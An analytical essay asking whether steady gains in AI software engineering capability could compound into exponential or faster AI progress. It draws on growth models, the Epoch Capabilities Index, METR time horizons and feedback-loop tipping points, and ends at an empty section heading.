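# Can linear growth in software engineering capability produce exponential progress?

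## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system can help build a better AI system, which then helps build an even better one. Software matters here because an AI model is software, and people use other software to clean its training data, train it across thousands of chips and test the result. AI companies now use their own models to write much of that code. If a model's programming skill rises a little each year, and each rise makes the next model easier to build, steady gains might produce exponential progress or something faster. But code review, scarce computing power ("compute") and the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems might offset those gains.

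### The two claims

Those who expect acceleration can argue from gradual gains in ability. AI developers spend much of their time writing and running code, so a model that codes slightly better speeds up research on its successor. That research yields training methods that get more out of the same chips, and the successor codes better still. If each round of improvement speeds up the next one enough, progress accelerates even with the same staff and hardware. Thresholds could add to the effect, because a model that can complete a whole research task, rather than nine-tenths of it, can work overnight without needing a person to finish the task.

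The model also doesn't have to be good at everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI development, so an AI system could speed up its own development while remaining a poor lawyer. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a reason to distrust extrapolation from earlier growth. The people who profited from agriculture, science and computers could never use their gains to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI system could run on more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms.

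Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) makes the best opposing case, and it grants most of this. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building models, and he expects socially destabilising change within a few years. He still expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He argues that runaway improvement needs a closed loop that yields bigger gains each time round and keeps running without losing efficiency, and he expects friction to break all of these conditions. AI agents are good at reducing a single number, such as a model's error on held-out text, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a lower error does not guarantee a model that people find more useful. He estimates that the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's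 behaviour. He also draws on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

Lambert bases his percentages on his judgement as a practitioner and offers no measured rate of loss. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect higher returns but no figure for them. Both sides accept that AI helps to build AI, but they disagree about how much of each gain carries over to the next round of AI development. More examples of AI helping to build AI will therefore not settle the matter.

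### Four meanings of "software capability"

People on both sides use "software capability" for at least four different quantities:

- what a model can do on test tasks, such as the share of a fixed set of programming problems that it solves;
- how much a developer produces with the model's help in a working week;
- how much useful software reaches the people who want it;
- how fast AI itself improves.

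A rise in one need not bring an equal rise in the next. Test designers favour problems that a program can mark as right or wrong, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that developers also train models on such problems. He argues that the resulting skill at code and mathematics, though real, does not imply progress in the other abilities that research needs. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Later models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can be able to build a research set-up without being able to decide what would answer the question.

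A programmer who writes twice as much code doesn't necessarily produce twice as much useful software, because someone has to check the extra code and some of it may be for features nobody wanted. The link from useful software to AI progress is weaker still, but it exists. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop runs more slowly than the one inside the research process, because somebody has to sell the product and build the data centre.

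### Linear, exponential and faster

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. All three start from 10 in the table.

| Period | Linear: add 10 | Exponential: double | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, 3, 4, then 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
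| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| 5 | 50 | 160 | 1,200 |

The columns are identical at period 2, so someone with only the first two readings could defend any of the three descriptions. By period 5 the right-hand column is 24 times the left-hand one. Linear growth also slows in percentage terms, from 100 per cent in the first step to 25 per cent in the last, so "AI keeps getting better at a steady rate" can mean that it improves by a constant amount each period or by a constant percentage.

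Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, though some writers treat it as if it had to get there on a particular date. It does in a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, explains that this happens only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a trip can never take less than, say, a week, growth can stay faster than exponential for as long as the loop runs and still be finite. Training and testing a model takes time, so finite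 growth is the relevant kind here, and it is the kind shown in the right-hand column of the table.

An exponential curve is also weaker evidence of self-improvement than it looks, because exponential growth in staff and chips can produce exponential progress without any help from AI. AI companies have been adding both at exponential rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute.

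### Feedback loops, elasticity, bottlenecks and thresholds

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. Compilers are the standard example in software. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can execute, and programmers often write it in the same language it translates, so each version builds the next. Suppose building the compiler takes 100 seconds. If the first round of improvement saves 10 seconds and each later round saves half as much as the one before, the build time never drops below 80 seconds, however many rounds follow. If each round instead cuts the remaining time by 10 per cent, the build time keeps halving about every six and a half rounds, without limit. Both are feedback loops, but the compiler's speed grows exponentially only in the second, because each round brings the same percentage improvement.

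Real compilers are closer to the fading case. An optimising compiler that compiles its own code produces a faster copy of itself, but the copy applies the same optimisations as the original, so a further pass gains nothing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses "recursive" only for software that improves its own ability to make improvements.

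Each link in such a chain has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If a team spends 50 minutes compiling its program and 50 minutes testing it before each release, making compiling one per cent faster makes the whole process about half a per cent faster, an elasticity of 0.5. If better tools cut compiling to 5 minutes, it accounts for only 5 of the remaining 55 minutes, and the elasticity falls to about 0.09. The 50 minutes of testing would remain even if compiling were instant.

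The tests in that example are a bottleneck, a step or input that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to training AI. If a model depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them, progress may surge for a while and then stall as the other algorithm comes to account for most of the cost. Progress can also stall when there is little room for improvement. For example, chip code that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can double its efficiency only once. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely. An acceleration over several months could therefore be real but temporary.

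A threshold effect occurs when a small gain produces a large change in outcome because it crosses a particular level. For example, many teams release a program only when it passes every automated test. If there are 100 tests, going from 98 passes to 99 changes nothing for users, but going from 99 to 100 allows the new version to be released.

Loops also have a threshold, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the first nuclear reactor, run by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. While that number was below one, the radiation rose and then leveled off each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further. After one more pull of twelve inches, the number reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky offers this as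 a simple illustration, and explicitly not as an argument that AI will behave like uranium. He also notes that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate which layer of bricks would bring the reactor to its threshold, while nobody understood the improvement of intelligence nearly as well, so a similar threshold in AI would be harder to predict.

### From Good's argument to the economists' reply

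The idea of a runaway loop goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In this passage, which Yudkowsky reprints, Good didn't specify how quickly the machines would improve, or whether each would be easier or harder to design than the last.

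The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues were unsure of its origin, but they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and plausibly coining it, in writings from 2001 and 2008. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI system that redesigns its own thinking processes. In a related 2008 essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that one improvement can make others possible, as he thought had happened in the evolution of the human brain.

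Writers have since applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to both weaker and stronger processes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it even where humans do almost all the work and the gains soon fade. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Two people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, which is a good reason to ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

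By 2013 Yudkowsky himself was treating this as a quantitative question. He described three scenarios: an "intelligence fizzle", in which linear gains in performance require exponentially more computing power; an "intelligence combustion", in which AI joins a world economy that keeps compounding; and an intelligence explosion, in which the returns on reinvested intelligence are well above break-even. He argued for the explosion but treated the size of the returns as an open problem.

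In a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. With a constant number of researchers, technology in that model cannot sustain even exponential growth. The historical record fits this model. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. They therefore answer Good that an explosion "may not follow if there are diminishing returns", or if a bottleneck stops the loop.

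Under the same model, Good could still be right. Once AI can do the research, making it more efficient is like adding researchers without adding chips, and the extra labour may more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether it does depends roughly on whether the product of the elasticities around the feedback loop exceeds one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that this product was below one but rising.

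### The order of the steps

A test of the claim has to begin with the scale, because the same record of progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. The next step is to describe each link in the feedback loop and identify the return at which the loop shifts from fading to accelerating. It makes sense to look for thresholds, such as the point at which nobody needs to check a model's work, only after that, because they matter most where they change the strength of a link. Measurement starts with how much more an individual developer gets done with AI than without it, then follows that gain through review, testing and release to see how much of it reaches finished software. Those findings, together with data on research and compute, are used to estimate the loop's strength, and the estimate is then compared with AI companies' records up to late 2026.

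## Choose the scale: the same progress can look linear or exponential

Between 2023 and 2026, the best AI models improved roughly linearly on one widely used scale and exponentially on another, mostly because the scales use different units. Progress was linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It was exponential on the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

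### How the ECI and the time horizon work

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale by way of the models that had taken several of them. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

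score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues then searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 known scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave the calculation no information about release dates or computing power, and the capability of the best models still came out as a roughly straight line over time.

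Epoch AI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so a model that scores 150 is not "20 per cent more capable" than one that scores 125. Since April 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before.

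METR starts from people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours; it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The comparison is also with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and not with an employee who knows the code.

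In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

### Converting points into minutes

The two formulas are nearly the same. Each subtracts a difficulty from an ability and passes the result through a logistic curve. In METR's formula the ability is log h, but METR reports h itself, in minutes. If METR reported log h instead, its trend would also be close to a straight line. The table lists METR's horizons beside the capabilities Ho and colleagues calculated. Those capabilities are in their original units, and one unit is worth about 24 ECI points.

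| Model | Release | Capability (Ho and colleagues) | 50% time horizon (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 214 minutes |

On the ECI, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain of 24.2 points. Over the same interval the horizon grew 61-fold, or a little under six doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a gain of about 4 points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every three months or slightly more.

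Other estimates of the number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon are slightly higher. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to a random sample of about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest. The formula, horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), gives about 4.5 ECI points per doubling. Epoch AI put the figure at roughly 5 points when it launched the index, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same figure for horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every four months. The conversion is good for trends but poor for single models, because companies specialise. Claude models, for example, do better on a leading coding benchmark than would be expected from their general capability.

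Linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in task length can thus be the same progress measured in different units. In that sense, linear growth in capability produces exponential progress without a feedback loop.

### Logarithmic returns to growing resources

Some commentators who know this still call AI progress linear, for a reason that goes beyond units. They argue that capability rises with the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same improvement. AI companies have been increasing their resources exponentially, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so capability rises linearly. On this view progress needn't stop, but its speed depends on how fast spending grows. If that growth fell to a third of its present rate, an improvement that recently took two and a half years would take seven or eight.

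Ho and colleagues' data support the first step. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, they fitted

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, so each doubling of compute adds just under 3 ECI points, whether it is the first doubling or the tenth. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it adds about 0.25 of Ho and colleagues' units annually. Better algorithms add about 0.30 more. The total matches the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved, as it should, because Ho and colleagues calculated the algorithmic part from what compute left unexplained.

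The split between the two is very uncertain, and algorithms could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, depending on the family. But if the central estimate is roughly right, about half of the progress came from research, and buying more chips does not by itself produce better algorithms. The argument for linear progress also takes the growth of resources as given. If AI speeds up research or earns the money for more chips, resources grow at a rising percentage rate. Logarithmic returns weaken this feedback loop, but capability still curves upward, even though each tenfold increase in resources produces the same improvement.

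### Where METR's measurements run out

METR has the least data for the longest time horizons it reports. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are also few failures to use in estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

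Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how imprecise the result becomes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's central estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

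The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as individual measurements. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models. Someone comparing the old chart with the new one could mistake that difference for an acceleration.

The required success rate affects the level of the horizon even more. On the older suite, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. In METR's formula the 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve, with a smaller β, means a wider gap between the two horizons. They can even move in opposite directions. METR tried replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, which made the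 hypothetical model strictly better than the real one. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, but its 50 per cent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to fit failures on easy tasks.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the whole measure, calling its combination of human time and a 50 per cent success rate arbitrary. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mainly on the passage's length, which has little to do with difficulty. They suggest that one reasonable collection of tasks could put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes.

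That is a strong objection to reading "four minutes" as a fact about GPT-4, but a weaker one to the exponential trend. If a different collection of tasks multiplied every model's horizon by 40, the doubling time would stay the same, and METR did find similar exponential trends at very different levels in other fields. The objection would undermine the trend only if the ratio between horizons measured at two bars, or on two collections, changed from one generation of models to the next.

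There is some evidence that it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. With a METR-style curve drawn through the two rates for each of those two months, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

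Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. But Naam also arrived at 16 minutes using OpenAI's fuller data, which he adjusted for tasks that no agent could have solved. He found much slower growth at 80 per cent than METR's trend would predict, and he estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on real work at OpenAI is one thirty-third of what ECI scores imply.

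Part of that gap comes from how tidy METR's tasks are. METR once rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports an average of 3.2 and no task above 8. Writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. Marcus and Davis were right that the bar and the tasks matter. The choice of bar and tasks matters most to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

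### A forecast of flattening, and the models released since

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, measured capability in minutes, as METR does, but disputed that its growth is exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models that METR had measured up to November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster up to an inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The sigmoid also fitted the data better, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential.

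The comparison of errors favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared error in minutes, so the few longest horizons counted most. METR had minimised error in the logarithm of the horizon, where a 20 per cent miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and they present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast to rely on.

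Later models still provide a test, because a sigmoid of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection. The leading models on either side of the June 2025 inflection were o3 and Grok 4, with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the task suite that Ge and colleagues used, so their ceiling must lie near 200 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer on METR's newer suite, which would raise the ceiling to roughly 310 minutes. Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling in February 2026, the month the paper came out, with a horizon of about 720 minutes, or 431 without the public tasks.

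In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, METR added much longer tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks of about a working week. The horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but a working week is about 2,400 minutes, so the horizon would still be above the ceiling even if the estimate were several times too high.

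Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, each with its own sigmoid: the base model and the "reasoning" that companies have trained into models since late 2024. The inflection for reasoning falls in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's until early July, so only models released after that can be used to distinguish the two forecasts. The reported 3.6-month doubling is evidence against a plateau in 2026, but one measurement a few months after the forecasts diverge cannot rule out a later plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, predicted that doubling times would go back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling is also evidence against that forecast, which still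 has a year to run.

The multiplicative model also explains how exponential growth can depend on a supply of new ideas. Suppose three technologies multiply together and each doubles once a year until it matures. Their product doubles three times a year at first, then twice, then once, and then stops growing. The product can keep growing exponentially as long as new technologies arrive as the old ones mature. METR says it does not fit a sigmoid because the early part of the curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data move the estimated ceiling enormously. For the same reason, the results from 2026 models rule out a ceiling at a few hours but cannot show that there is no higher one.

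### Compute saved and money

Algorithmic efficiency avoids some of these problems. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it has been growing about sixfold a year. Progress is exponential on this scale, while the same improvements add a constant 0.3 units a year to capability. Measuring efficiency requires knowing only that two models are equally capable, not how much better one is than another, so stretching or squeezing the ECI would leave efficiency unchanged. Efficiency is also a direct product of AI research, which makes it the natural scale for a feedback loop that runs through research.

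Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, however. Ho and colleagues estimated annual gains of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold for three LLaMA families, and could not explain why the third was so much higher. They also had to assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. If some algorithms help mainly at large scale, part of what looks like steady research progress comes from buying more chips.

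Revenue has the opposite strengths. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is hard to game. By his count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, which is faster than exponential. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and when two companies grow at different steady rates, their combined growth speeds up as the faster one becomes a larger share of the total. If one company starts at 90 and triples each year while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold. Revenue can also grow because more customers adopt a product that has not improved.

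METR has tried to measure AI research ability in money with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first use, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People in the contest had spent roughly $2,500 for each one per cent of extra speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, and the newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. A rise from zero has no doubling time, but the measure can still show when an AI system starts to be worth paying for as a researcher.

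### What "linear" can establish

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that telling whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling requires an interval scale, on which each extra unit always means the same improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because a small step in a score may be a large step in usefulness, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the ECI is not evidence against a feedback loop, and METR's exponential is not evidence for one. Exponential growth in compute alone could produce both trends.

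Calling progress "linear" is still useful once the scale is named, because a change of pace is easy to see against a straight line. The choice of units is also less likely to explain a sudden change, since a smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, and the break remains. Ho and colleagues found such a break in April 2024, when the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four months or less.

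The evidence for that break is good but not conclusive. The method Ho and colleagues used also found accelerations in 38 per cent of artificial data sets that contained none. They link the faster progress to reasoning models, although the break came some months before the first of these. Even if the break were certain, its cause would still be unclear, because a new training method, a surge in spending or AI-assisted research could each produce one. Telling these causes apart requires data on research inputs and an account of how the output of each round of research feeds into the next.

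## Write down the feedback loop and find its tipping point

When Jones's growth model is applied to AI, better AI supplies more research labour, but new ideas become harder to find. With staff and chips held fixed, the model has a tipping point above which this feedback loop accelerates and below which it fades.

### Jones's equation, applied to AI

If the technology that researchers improve is algorithmic efficiency, A, Jones's equation reads

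rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is research labour and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ allows for people getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

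growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

When β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. If a fixed team first doubles efficiency in one year, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four, so efficiency grows only linearly.

A company has to keep hiring to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate. Each doubling of research labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. These effects cancel when efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of labour. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If research labour doubles every year and efficiency settles at 0.8 doublings a year, r is 0.8.

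There is no loop yet, because the labour comes from outside. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* closes the loop by assuming that AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = c × A, where c is a constant stock of compute. The growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = δ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is smaller than β, so that r is below 1, growth slows with every doubling. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential.

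### Ten doublings at three returns

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) turns this into a rule for doubling times. In the version without experiments, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies the rule with β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| Return to research (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
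|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 70 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms 1,024 times as efficient. Even the fading loop reaches that level in about 20 years with no new chips, far sooner than linear growth would. "Fading" means only that the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

The three loops are also hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 13.8 months at r = 0.8 and 10.4 months at r = 1.2. Estimates of algorithmic progress are much too rough for anyone to detect a difference of that size, since Ho and colleagues' figures for three families of models ranged from fourfold to twentyfold a year.

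The bottom row needs a correction. With β = 1, a return of 1.2 requires λ = 1.2, meaning that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output. Jones's model rules this out by capping λ at 1. The same return is allowed with λ = 1 and β = 5/6, which takes 75 months instead of 70, or with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which takes 90. These times differ because the loop's speed depends on the difference between λ and β, even though their ratio determines whether it accelerates.

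A bigger weakness is the assumption that research consists only of thinking. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if better software doesn't make those experiments much cheaper. Davidson and Houlden therefore define research effort as

research effort = labour^α × experimental compute^(1−α)

With compute fixed, only labour grows, and r × α has to exceed 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5, so the tipping point for r rises to 2, and an r of 1.2 gives a product of only 0.6. Even this formula may still overstate the benefit of extra labour, because it assumes that doubling labour always helps by the same percentage, however few chips each AI researcher has left for experiments.

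Epoch AI measures A by the hours of human-equivalent research that AI systems produce from a given amount of computation, which depends on how much computation it takes to run them. Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic efficiency from the computation needed to train them. Some improvements reduce both amounts, but others reduce only the computation needed for training, and Epoch AI cautions that data on training efficiency do not match its model exactly.

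### What each index point has to add

People still do much of the research at AI companies, so a usable version of the loop has to allow for AI that helps without replacing anyone. Cunningham and colleagues build one in which capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), raises research effort. Suppose that each extra ECI point multiplies research effort by a fixed factor, m, while staff and compute stay the same. Suppose also that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds d points to the index, as the logarithmic relationship between compute and capability implies. One doubling of efficiency then multiplies research effort by m^d, which amounts to d × log₂ m doublings of effort. The return to research converts those into further doublings of efficiency, so

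strength of the loop = r × d × log₂ m

If the strength is below 1, the index rises by less and less each year. At exactly 1 it rises in a straight line, and above 1 it curves upward. The model in which AI does all the research and needs no experiments is the special case where research effort doubles each time efficiency does, so the index's path depends only on r.

The value of d is uncertain. Estimates are just under 3 points per doubling from Ho and colleagues' LLaMA families, and about 4.5 from the comparison across models that Cunningham and colleagues use. With d = 4.5, r = 1 and β = 1, the tipping point comes when each point adds about 17 per cent to research effort. (Cunningham and colleagues work in logarithms, where the same threshold is about 0.15, and they estimate that the recent gain is closer to 0.09.) If the first 4.5 points take 12 months, the fifth batch of 4.5 points takes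 35 months when each point adds 10 per cent to research effort, 12 months at 17 per cent, and three and a half months at 25 per cent.

The loop can therefore sustain linear growth in the index by itself only if each point raises research effort by a large enough percentage. If each point instead added the equivalent of ten researchers, it would raise effort by 10 per cent at a company with 100 researchers, but by only 1 per cent once effort had grown to the equivalent of 1,000. As long as ideas keep getting harder to find, such a loop eventually becomes too weak to sustain linear growth.

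### What today's straight line shows

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading AI companies is growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. When outside inputs grow exponentially, progress settles into a straight line if the loop has any strength below 1, or if there is no loop at all. The ECI's straight line would put the loop exactly at its tipping point only if staff and compute had stayed fixed.

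A company with a feedback loop can produce the same line as one without. Imagine two companies where r and β are 1 and algorithmic efficiency doubles twice a year. The first gets no help from its AI and quadruples its outside research inputs every year. The second only doubles them, but has a loop with a strength of 0.5. A steady loop multiplies the pace that outside inputs would produce by 1/(1 − strength), which here is 2, so the second company progresses just as fast as the first. If both then stop adding staff and chips, the first slows down more. Its fourth doubling after the freeze takes 69 months, while the second company's takes 20.

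If a company's loop were at the tipping point, its index would curve upward while its inputs were growing. At a strength of 1, greater efficiency no longer lowers the growth rate, so adding staff or chips raises that rate permanently. A long straight line during rapid hiring and building is therefore weak evidence that the loop was below its tipping point.

A nearly straight ECI trend is weak evidence about the loop's strength, partly because that strength can change without much visible effect. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the steady pace by only 12 per cent, which would be easy to miss in the ECI, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. The loop could therefore strengthen for years while the trend stays almost straight, and then the trend could bend sharply. To detect this earlier, an outsider would need to know how fast research inputs were growing as well as how fast the models were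 improving.

### Ord on growth to infinity

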